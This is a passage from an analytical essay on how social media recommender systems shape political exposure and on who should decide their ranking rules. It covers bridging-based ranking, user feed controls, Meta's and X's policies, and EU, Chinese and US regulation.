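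*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) also lists equal representation among the aims of a deliberative recommender, along with a rational tone and a search for consensus. But challenging every reader equally doesn't give the parties equal space. Suppose everyone in the example sees 70 posts from the party they oppose and 30 from their own. Party A then gets 46% of the posts shown and party B gets 54%, because party A has more supporters, who mostly see posts from party B.

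Personalisation can hide the problem completely. Suppose 60% of users vote for party A and 40% for party B, and each user sees only posts from their own party. Each party's share of views then matches its share of votes, so an auditor who checked only the totals would approve the feed, even though no user sees anything from the other side.

No rule is neutral in every sense, so the operator has to choose one and defend it. The choice is more credible if the operator publishes it well before an election and sticks to it even when it helps a party it opposes. The operator can test its commitment by asking whether it would keep the rule if the parties' results were swapped. It is steering users if it divides posts in proportion to votes while party A leads, then switches to equal exposure once party B overtakes it.

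### Less politics for everyone

A platform could also show everyone fewer party posts. The liberal theories in Helberger's account offer some support for this. She quotes the political communication scholar Jesper Strömbäck, who thinks it is too much to demand that people spend their lives keeping up with the news, and that they are free to watch cat videos instead. She also describes John Zaller's "burglar alarm" standard, under which the media only need to alert citizens to urgent problems. A feed could follow this standard by showing little politics in ordinary weeks and more in a crisis or before an election.

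Showing less politics gives the operator fewer chances to favour a party, and many users might be grateful. But it can reduce some parties' exposure much more than others'. Suppose voters hear about an established party 100 times a month on television and 20 times in their feeds, and about a new party 5 times on television and 20 times in their feeds. If the platform cuts party posts by three quarters, the established party goes from 120 mentions to 105, a loss of 12.5%, while the new party goes from 25 to 10, a loss of 60%.

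Lazar argues that people who want to hold a government or a company to account first have to find one another, and that shared attention on platforms helps them do it. He also argues that politics and entertainment overlap too much to separate. A comedian's sketch about the prime minister is both. When a patient posts about a long wait in hospital, the opposition may see it as a political issue, while the government may see it as a complaint about one hospital. A platform that shows less political content has to classify such posts, and its decisions could favour whoever is in power.

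It is a good idea to let users choose to see less political content. Reducing it for everyone is harder to defend, especially where people have few other ways to hear about new parties.

### Steering toward democratic goods

The remaining position is that a feed may steer users only toward things a democracy needs whichever party wins, such as accurate information, varied views or less hostility. Stray and colleagues point out that some values conflict because what suits individuals doesn't always suit society. Entertaining posts, for example, may satisfy users now without helping to create the informed public that benefits everyone later. On this view, an operator that serves only individual users neglects the interests of society.

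Lazar gives this position its fullest defence. His theory of communicative justice is about how those who shape public communication should promote what people need from it while respecting them as equals. To limit disagreement, he wants platforms to focus on goods that benefit people whatever else they want in life. These include forming accurate beliefs, acting together with others, and what he calls civic robustness, a public's ability to organise in response to those who govern it. Voters on the left and right both have reason to want these goods. He admits that people will still disagree about which posts are deceptive or manipulative, and that complete neutrality is probably impossible.

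Even a standard that everyone accepts can have partisan effects. Suppose parties A and B each publish 100 posts, and 4 of A's and 12 of B's contain false claims. If a feed stops recommending those posts, it can still recommend 96 from A and 88 from B. The operator can justify this difference if it would apply the same standard with the figures reversed and can show that its fact-checking is equally reliable for both parties. If it wrongly flags more of B's accurate posts than A's, part of the gap is due to bias.

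*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) cites research suggesting that indiscriminately showing people posts from the other side can make relations worse. A participatory recommender might nudge someone who reads only one side's news to try the other side's, but Helberger acknowledges that the line between informing, educating and manipulating people is then hard to draw. Telling readers why an article from the other side has appeared, and letting them turn such suggestions off, would remove much of the worry about manipulation.

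Reducing hostility seems more promising, since an experiment on X found that moving hostile posts up or down changes how people feel about the other party. But improving one democratic outcome can worsen another. Ovadya and Thorburn mention a study in which one intervention reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence, so a platform that measured only animosity would have judged it a success.

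### How bridging-based ranking works

Ovadya and Thorburn propose ranking posts partly by whether they increase mutual understanding and trust across social divides. This approach, which they call bridging, aims to improve how people disagree without trying to make them agree.

A bridging system first collects reactions, such as likes or votes. It uses them to build what Ovadya and Thorburn call a relation model, a map of who tends to side with whom. Polis, a tool that Taiwan has used for public consultations, is a simple example. Participants vote on one another's comments, and the software records each vote as +1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement or 0 for a pass. It places people with similar votes close together on the map and sorts them into two to five groups.

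Next, the system calculates how well each post bridges the groups. One possible signal is diverse approval, or approval from people who normally disagree. X uses a version of this in Community Notes, which lets users add explanations to misleading posts. X shows a note publicly only if raters with different viewpoints have found it helpful.

Finally, the system predicts this signal for new posts and adds it to the ranking score along with engagement. The operator can check the results with surveys such as a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the two largest parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). If someone's ratings change from 80 and 20 to 75 and 30, the gap has fallen from 60 to 45.

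In the electorate of 60% party A supporters and 40% party B supporters, three posts might do as follows. Ovadya and Thorburn don't prescribe a single formula for diverse approval, so this example uses the lower of the two groups' approval rates.

| Post | Likes among A's supporters | Likes among B's supporters | Likes per 100 viewers | Diverse approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A attacks party B | 70% | 5% | 44 | 5 |
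| Mayors from both parties propose a flood barrier | 40% | 35% | 38 | 35 |
| Party B attacks party A | 10% | 70% | 34 | 10 |

Party A's attack ranks first on likes alone. If the platform multiplies diverse approval by a weight and adds it to the likes, the flood barrier moves to the top at any weight above 0.2. At a weight of 1, the flood barrier scores 73, compared with 49 for party A's attack and 44 for party B's.

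### Whether bridging favours moderates

This ranking doesn't use party labels, but the example suggests that it rewards compromise. Ovadya and Thorburn argue that bridging doesn't mean bringing everyone to the centre, because diverse approval requires only a positive response, which people can have despite real disagreement.

Whether that works depends on what the system measures. Suppose a member of party B wants to abolish private schools and describes the experiences that convinced her. Only 5% of party A's supporters like the post, since a like usually suggests agreement, but 35% might say it helped them understand the other side. A system that counts likes would rank the post no higher than an insult, while one that asks about understanding could rank it with the flood barrier. Likes are much easier to collect than survey answers, so a simple version of bridging will probably rely on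 them and favour moderates.

Some causes also start out with little approval from opponents. Campaigners for women's right to vote offended many people, and a feed that rewarded broad approval would probably have given them less reach. Ovadya and Thorburn take this kind of objection seriously, citing arguments that even destructive conflict may drive social change. They also note that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. Posts expressing that prejudice would score well for bridging unless a separate rule counted against them.

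Ovadya and Thorburn ask how a system can tell deep political divides from harmless ones, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing. A system that treats the split between parties A and B as the only important divide may count a small third party's supporters as part of one of those camps. If operators measure only approval, puppy videos may rank highest, and the feed would then show less politics without anyone having decided that it should. A party could also set up fake accounts that pose as its opponents and approve its posts.

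Bridging can ignore party names and still favor some ways of doing politics. If party A seeks compromise more often than party B, party A will gain. An operator can defend that result if it states its aim openly and would accept the same result if it favored party B. The operator also has to compare bridging with the ranking it would replace. As Ovadya and Thorburn point out, ranking for engagement rarely gets the same scrutiny, although it also has political side effects.

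### Hunting, veganism and pilgrimage

A vote, unlike a hobby such as climbing, gives a citizen a small share of authority over other people. In that respect, steering votes differs in kind from steering hobbies, even if a hobby costs a lot or a vote changes little. But many interests are partly political. Lazar doubts that anyone can confine politics to one part of public communication, since people eventually discuss it in every medium they have.

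Hunting is a hobby, but hunters often care about laws on guns and land. Suppose a feed interests 20,000 hikers in hunting, and becoming a hunter makes each of them 5 percentage points more likely to vote for party A. The party would gain about 1,000 votes. If the feed suggests hunting because hikers tend to enjoy it, and would still do so if hunters favoured party B, the votes are a side effect. But if the operator promotes hunting over birdwatching because hunters vote for party A, it is indirectly steering people toward a party, and the argument from equality applies in full. The content also matters, since a video about a candidate's record on gun laws is about an election, unlike one about tracking deer.

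Veganism can be a diet, a moral conviction or a political cause. Suggesting a lentil stew to the cook is no more troubling than suggesting a climbing video. Showing the cook a series of slaughterhouse films to convince them that eating meat is wrong is more troubling. Defenders can say that animals' suffering is a much stronger reason to influence people than crowding in a famous city. Critics can reply that people reasonably disagree about what humans owe to animals, and that an operator places itself above millions of people when it tries to settle the matter for them. The critics have a point, but becoming vegan doesn't give the cook authority over anyone, so the objection applies less strongly than it does to parties. It becomes as strong only when the feed promotes laws or candidates.

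Religious travel shows that steering can be especially serious even when it doesn't affect votes. If someone searches for a pilgrimage route, a feed can help by showing train times and places to stay. But if it uses beautiful pictures of shrines to draw people with weak religious ties toward a particular faith, many would object as strongly as they would to party steering, because they believe people are entitled to settle questions of faith for themselves. Recommending a visit to a cathedral for its architecture doesn't raise this problem.

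Some destinations are more directly political. When two communities claim the same shrine and call it by different names, a travel app that lists only one community's name for it supports that community's claim. The operator could easily list both.

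## Who may decide how users are influenced

A travel app can show both names of a disputed shrine, but a feed can put only one item first. When users' preferences don't settle which item that should be, the users themselves, the company or a government has to choose. It matters whether those who choose know enough to do it well, what they stand to gain, who can hold them to account, and how easily an unhappy user can get away from them.

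### What users say they accept

In late 2019, just over 1,000 people aged 18 to 65 in each of Germany, Great Britain and the United States answered an online survey about personalisation, which means using data about people to choose what each of them sees. Most were happy with personal recommendations for entertainment and shopping, but many objected to personalisation when politics was involved.

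| Answer | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised film and music recommendations are acceptable | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| Personalised shopping recommendations are acceptable | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Personalised political advertising is unacceptable | 61% | 61% | 51% |
| Using people's political views to personalise is unacceptable | 71% | 59% | 49% |

Opinion on news varied more between countries. In Germany, 57% of respondents opposed personalised news in social media feeds, as did 51% in Britain, while 62% of Americans approved of it. People on the left and right gave similar answers, so a platform can't dismiss unease about political personalisation as partisan.

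The answers give some support to treating the cook and the voter differently, but they don't establish what a platform should do. The questions were about personalisation, and a platform can also steer people without it, for example by putting party A's posts at the top of everyone's feed. Fewer than half the respondents in each country knew that social media companies use AI to put together news feeds, so many of them were judging a practice they didn't know was in use. Attitudes may also have changed since 2019.

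Between 64% and 75% of respondents, depending on the country, rated personalised services as more acceptable on average than the collection of the data those services need. A company could cite these respondents' views on the services, while a regulator could cite the same respondents' views on data collection.

### Controls that platforms offer

A platform can also ask each user directly. In December 2025, Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" in the United States. It shows people a summary of their main interests and lets them type in topics for Reels, the app's short videos, according to Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025). Meta soon offered it to everyone who uses the app in English. People can delete topics, name some they want less of and highlight three for the coming year, but they can't ask for fewer ads, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to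 personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*.

Threads, Meta's rival to X, lets users change their feeds for three days by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and describes in ordinary language what they want. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) gives the examples of wanting more posts during a live basketball game and fewer about a television series that the user hasn't caught up on. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds, according to Digital Watch's *Threads users can now personalise algorithms with Dear Algo feature*. Meta's *User Control* also lists a Facebook feed of updates from friends and custom feeds on Threads about chosen topics or people.

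X lets users mute words, mark a post or topic as uninteresting and switch to the chronological "Following" feed. Marking posts can be worth the effort. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that the formula Twitter published in 2023 heavily weighted the prediction that a user would react negatively, but the institute would have preferred more explicit controls.

There is little evidence that many people use such tools. Stray and colleagues list "recommender controls that people use" among the field's open problems, and Brown quotes their observation that many users don't see the value in engaging with controls. About a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had already chosen X's chronological feed, but active users who join a study may not be typical. Respondents to the 2019 survey also reported taking few steps to protect their data privacy, although more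 than 80% in each country worried about it.

Brown argues that this record shouldn't count against newer designs because it comes from buttons such as "See fewer posts like this". Someone who never opens a settings menu might still write a sentence telling a feed what they want. That is plausible, but a person who is content to scroll has no more reason to write a sentence than to press a button.

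Whether the controls work is a separate question. Engadget's reporter added snowboarding as a topic and was surprised at how quickly the videos seemed to adjust, although the system labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. One person's trial is weak evidence, and even many satisfied users wouldn't prove that the controls work. Stray and colleagues cite research suggesting that placebo controls, which change nothing, may make users more satisfied, and other research suggesting that users may not notice large effects from controls that do work.

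A request may also have only a weak effect on the ranking. Suppose a user asks for less politics, and the platform takes half a point off the score of every political post. A partisan attack that scored 2.5 falls to 2.0 and still ranks above a recipe at 1.8. If the platform took off a full point, the recipe would rank higher. Meta did not disclose how it weighs Dear Algo requests against other signals, or what happens when two of them conflict, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

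Meta could test whether the feature works by randomly splitting volunteers in half, then acting on one group's requests immediately and the other group's a week later. If, during that week, the first group's feeds change as requested and the second group's don't, the feature works. If both groups are equally pleased during that week, much of their satisfaction would come from having been asked.

### A setting records one moment

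Even a control that works perfectly can only carry out what the user wanted when they set it. Someone tired of an election campaign may ask for less politics in October, forget about the setting, and four years later have a feed that still hides a campaign they might have wanted to follow. Dear Algo has the opposite fault, because its requests last only three days. That is about right for following a basketball game but far too short for someone who wants climbing videos to help them learn the hobby.

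X's ranking relies instead on the last 128 posts that a user engaged with, according to Social Media Today. For someone who reacts to 60 posts a day, that covers about two days. This record keeps up with changing interests, but it can't distinguish a new interest from a few days of unusual behaviour, and it doesn't measure whether the user is glad of the change.

A platform could make settings last longer and then ask users about them again. After three months, it might tell a user that climbing videos have grown from 2% to 30% of their feed and ask whether to continue, go back or try something else. The user could then respond to the change itself, which they can't do when they first choose a topic. Three months of watching climbing may already have influenced their answer, but they would at least see where they started, which feeds rarely show.

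Users can also choose things that harm them. Stray and colleagues consider a recommender that can infer that someone has an eating disorder, when research indicates that diet videos make such people worse. They ask whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, to refuse the videos the person has asked for. If users have the final say, the recommender must show the videos, which is hard to accept in a serious case. But a platform with the final say must diagnose people from their clicks, and it will sometimes be wrong about a healthy person who wants to lose weight. A warning and a pause before the videos start would be easier to defend than a secret refusal, because the person could still disagree.

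Users know their own lives better than anyone else does and bear many of the consequences, so they are the natural people to decide about the cook's hobby. They are much less well placed to judge effects on others, such as the residents of a crowded city, who can't change the settings on visitors' recommender systems.

### Letting someone else do the ranking

Most people lack the time and knowledge to design a feed, but they could have somebody else do it. Brown describes proposals for "middleware", outside services that would rank posts from a user's existing accounts by their own rules. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama suggests, for example, that a nonprofit coalition of universities could provide a filter and vouch for the reliability of sources. Bluesky, a smaller social network, already lets its users pick feeds that other people and organisations have built.

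The main attraction of letting outside services rank posts is that people could stop using a company's ranking without leaving the platform their friends use. If these services competed for users, a climbing club could run a feed for beginners and a broadcaster could run one for news.

But a middleware provider has its own motives. If its feed is free, it may be paid by hotels or betting companies, and users would have to judge several rankings instead of one. Party A could also offer a feed, and its supporters might gladly choose it. Even if the feed were openly partisan, it could leave citizens knowing less about one another, and no individual user has much reason to prevent that.

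A more ambitious proposal in Brown's article is an assistant, built on a large language model, that would find content across platforms according to the user's explicit wishes. This could free people from a platform's objective, but it would move the problem of influence to the assistant. The company running it would learn what its users hope to become, which is more than their clicks reveal, and would have a greater opportunity to change those hopes.

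### Meta turns politics down and up again

Most people don't change the settings, so in practice the company decides. Meta's handling of political posts is the best-documented example, because the company kept a public log of its changes.

In January 2021, weeks after rioters stormed the US Capitol, Mark Zuckerberg said on an earnings call that he wanted to "turn down the temperature" and discourage divisive conversations (SiliconANGLE, *Facebook will now start reducing the amount of political content*, 2021). That is a goal for public life, and it would be a reason to show less politics even to people who enjoy it. Two weeks later, Facebook product directors Stepanov and Gupta gave a reason based on users' wishes, writing in *Political Content in Feeds* (2021) that people didn't want politics to take over their feeds.

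They began by showing less of it to a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and then in the United States. Posts from official government agencies were exempt. The exemption makes sense for flood warnings, but a government can also publicise its achievements through its ministries, which the opposition can't do.

In later tests, starting in August 2021, the company changed how it ranked political posts, giving less weight to the prediction that someone would comment or share and more to the prediction that they would react negatively. Stepanov and Gupta report that people in the tests said they saw less content they didn't find valuable. In July 2022, the company applied the lower weights on comments and shares worldwide. Political posts made up about 3% of what people saw on Facebook in the United States, or six posts for someone who sees 200 a day, so the average user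 may barely have noticed the change. Publishers of political news had more reason to notice it, since the company had warned them to expect less traffic.

The company went further on its other apps in February 2024, when Instagram (2024) announced that it and Threads wouldn't proactively recommend political content from accounts people didn't follow. This limit was on by default, but users could turn it off in their settings. The Markup's *Instagram creators check if your posts are political* (2024) describes the setting as "quietly released" and mentions that many tutorials later appeared on how to opt out. If people have to learn about a setting from a stranger's tutorial, we can infer little about what they want from the fact that they haven't changed it.

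On 7 January 2025, Meta reversed course in the same announcement that ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg named "recent elections" as a catalyst for the changes. The company's log shows that in September 2024, people who moved away from Facebook's default setting might see more politics, while by May 2025, people who turned off the default would see less. The reversal therefore also changed the setting for people who had never touched it.

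Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, says the company doesn't want to get between people and posts they may find valuable. Instagram used almost the same phrase in 2024 to explain why it would still show political posts from accounts people followed but stop recommending those from other accounts. The principle fits both the 2024 and 2025 policies, which suggests that Meta didn't choose either policy because of it.

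Users' wishes may have changed between 2022 and 2025. A presidential election could have made people more interested in politics, and Meta says it had tested various approaches. Meta may also have wanted a better relationship with the incoming US government. The timing fits both explanations, and Zuckerberg's remark about elections doesn't distinguish between them. Outsiders could judge better if Meta had published the results of its tests. *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University, recommends a duty to publish combined experiment results and calls for independent audits.

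Meta was competent to make the decision because it could compare rankings on millions of people and survey them afterwards, which no user or ministry can do. Its accountability was much weaker. A reader who liked the quieter feed could switch back to it, but no one outside the company could require Meta to explain why it had changed the default for everyone.

### What X says its ranking is for

X's statements about its aims are harder to reconcile. According to X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*, the feed should deliver the best of what is happening in the world and give users a positive experience. X's *Our approach to recommendations* adds that recommendations become better at delivering that experience the more people engage. In January 2025, however, Elon Musk complained that too much negativity was increasing the time people spent on X but not the time they were glad to have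 spent. "Our goal is to maximize unregretted user-seconds," he wrote, in a post that Social Media Today quotes.

Musk's goal is the more thoughtful one, since it is close to a test of whether people endorse what they did. But the ranking needs some way to measure regret, which is not among the 15 reactions that the model predicts, according to the notes to X's May 2026 code. The nearest are marking a post as uninteresting and muting, blocking or reporting someone, all of which lower a post's score. A person who regrets an hour of angry scrolling may do none of these things and come back the next evening.

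X also claims in its policy on recommendations that no signal has a fixed weight greater than another. Under its August 2026 weights, a reply counted ten times as much as a like. The statement may describe an older system, or mean only that the weights change over time, but a user who relied on it would misunderstand the feed.

X doesn't claim to be neutral about content. In the same policy, it calls free speech a human right but says no one has a right to have X amplify their posts. It also lists posts it tries not to recommend, including hacked material and posts that promote weapons or regulated drugs. During elections and crises, X may also show users messages that counter misleading stories before they spread. Correcting a false polling date this way protects every party's voters, but deciding which account of a candidate's record is misleading is much closer to taking part in the election,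 and X's owner has publicly endorsed a presidential candidate.

Publishing the code lets outsiders check some of this. In a submission to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, X said its goal was full transparency about how its systems work, and stressed that users' own controls affect what they see. After a later code release, heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reported that it remained unclear exactly how the algorithm evaluates content. The August 2026 weights filled part of that gap. Critics can use them to show that X rewards replies, but the weights don't give critics a way to stop it.

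### European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act mostly regulates how platforms make these decisions and leaves the content of the feed to them. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language, in their terms and conditions, the main factors that determine what their recommenders suggest and why some matter more than others. If a platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them easily where the feed appears.

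Two further duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Article 38 requires them to offer, for each recommender, at least one option, such as a chronological feed, that doesn't rely on profiling (evaluating people from their personal data). Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks their services create, including harm to elections and public debate, and how their recommenders contribute to them. They must then reduce those risks, and outside auditors check their compliance. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

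Article 38 gives users a choice of feed, but a company can make that choice tiresome to keep. Facebook and Instagram returned people to the ranked feed when they reopened the app, and the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep users on the feed they had chosen until they changed it themselves.

Article 34 gives regulators a much wider power, and the European Commission has used it to examine how feeds handle politics. In April 2024, it opened proceedings against Meta that covered the demotion of political content, asking whether users had enough information and whether the policy endangered public debate. Meta dropped the policy nine months later, before the Commission reached a decision. In December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election, the Commission opened a case about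 TikTok's recommender and its handling of election risks. In January 2025, the Commission demanded internal documents about X's recommender, and a year later it widened that investigation to include X's switch to a ranking based on Grok.

Regulation of design has progressed slowly. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback and highly personalised recommendations broke the law because they were addictive. TikTok can still contest this finding. The €120 million fine that X received in December 2025 concerned its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, so it didn't settle anything about ranking.

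DSA Observatory's *Making Recommender Systems Work for People* argues that enforcement must go beyond current disclosure and defaults, and that regulators should look at long-term effects and at what people hope for when they think ahead. Measuring those effects would help with addictive feeds, where many users agree about the harm, but it is riskier with political views. A regulator that could order a platform to promote people's "forward-looking" preferences would need a way to find out what those preferences are, and it shouldn't be allowed to decide them itself.

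Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban can apply even if nobody intended these effects. The article also covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

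A feed that led a heavily indebted user step by step to a betting app could plausibly fall under this ban, because the losses would be easy to show. The feed that frightened anxious voters at night is a harder case. Its techniques look manipulative, but a court would have to decide whether a changed vote counts as significant harm to the voter or to anyone else. The Act also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. Once those provisions apply, they will require risk management and human oversight for such systems but will not ban them.

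### Official values in China, protected curation in America

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, require platforms to uphold "mainstream" values and to display content that conforms to them in prominent places, such as home screens and lists of trending topics. In practice, the Communist Party decides what counts as mainstream. Services that could influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the authorities.

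The same rules give users rights that many Americans lack. Platforms must let people turn off recommendations based on personal characteristics and delete the labels those recommendations rely on. They must not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. These measures protect users from companies but not from the state, because someone who turns off personalisation can still see the officially favoured stories at the top of the screen.

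A government in this position does badly on the tests of competence and motive. It can't know which beliefs would serve each of a billion people, and it gains from the ones that keep it in power. Citizens also can't vote it out for choosing badly, and leaving a country is far harder than leaving an app. Democracies promote some values too, for example in schools, but parents and voters can contest the curriculum in public. Under the Chinese rules, complaints would go to the people whose opinions the rules favour.

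American law leaves most of the power with the platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws applied to. But the majority wrote that a platform makes expressive choices when it compiles a feed by its own content standards, and that the First Amendment protects these choices. A state, the majority said, may not override them just to get a better balance of opinion.

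The majority left open whether the law protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards of their own. This gives companies an odd incentive to set such standards, because a company that deliberately favours thoughtful posts has a stronger claim to protection than one whose software has merely learned that outrage gets clicks. X says that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most fixed rules from its ranking, which brings that part of its system closer to the kind the Court did not rule on. But X also has a list of content it won't recommend, which is a content standard of its own.

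Treating a feed as the company's speech can also make the company responsible for what it recommends. In August 2024, a federal appeals court let a mother sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a dangerous challenge that had appeared in her feed. The court reasoned that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so platforms' immunity for other people's posts didn't cover them. At least one other appeals court has since read that immunity more broadly.

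Congress and the states need not stay out of this entirely. They could require every platform to disclose its main ranking factors without dictating which party to promote, although companies may still challenge such a law as compelled speech. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's European proposals focus on this kind of rule, and they would often benefit American users too.

### Splitting the decision

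Choosing among users, companies and states is easier if no single one of them has to decide everything. The cook can decide about climbing. The company may suggest it, but the cook should be able to stop the suggestions for good with one tap, and the company should have to say if someone paid for them.

When travel apps recommend a city, someone needs to represent the people who live there. A city council could publish the number of weekend visitors it can cope with, and travel apps could rank the city lower as visitor numbers approached that limit. The council knows more than app companies do about the pressure on buses and housing, and residents can vote it out. But it will tend to protect its own city at the expense of neighbouring ones, so a regional or national authority may have to settle disputes between councils.

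Companies and governments both have a conflict of interest when recommender systems influence votes, because a company may want favours from the winner and the government is competing to win. A state can still safely require measures that work the same way whoever is in power, such as disclosure, a lasting choice of feed for users, and access for independent auditors. Ordering platforms to promote particular opinions is not safe, because the effect of the order depends on who is in power. The duty to reduce risks to public debate falls between these, because the phrase is vague enough for a hostile government to stretch. That duty is safer where courts can overrule the regulator and the regulator must publish its reasons.

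Someone must still choose between, for example, giving parties equal exposure and dividing it by their share of the vote. Stray and colleagues suggest surveys, interviews and deliberation as ways to involve the people a recommender affects, though they consider how to design these processes an open problem. A platform could, for instance, ask 150 randomly chosen citizens to spend several weekends on the question a year before an election, and commit in advance to the rule they pick. These citizens would have less to gain than the company or the government. But the company would still write the question unless that task was given to someone else. A panel from one country also can't represent users in another, so a global platform would need many panels and might have to apply different rules in different countries.
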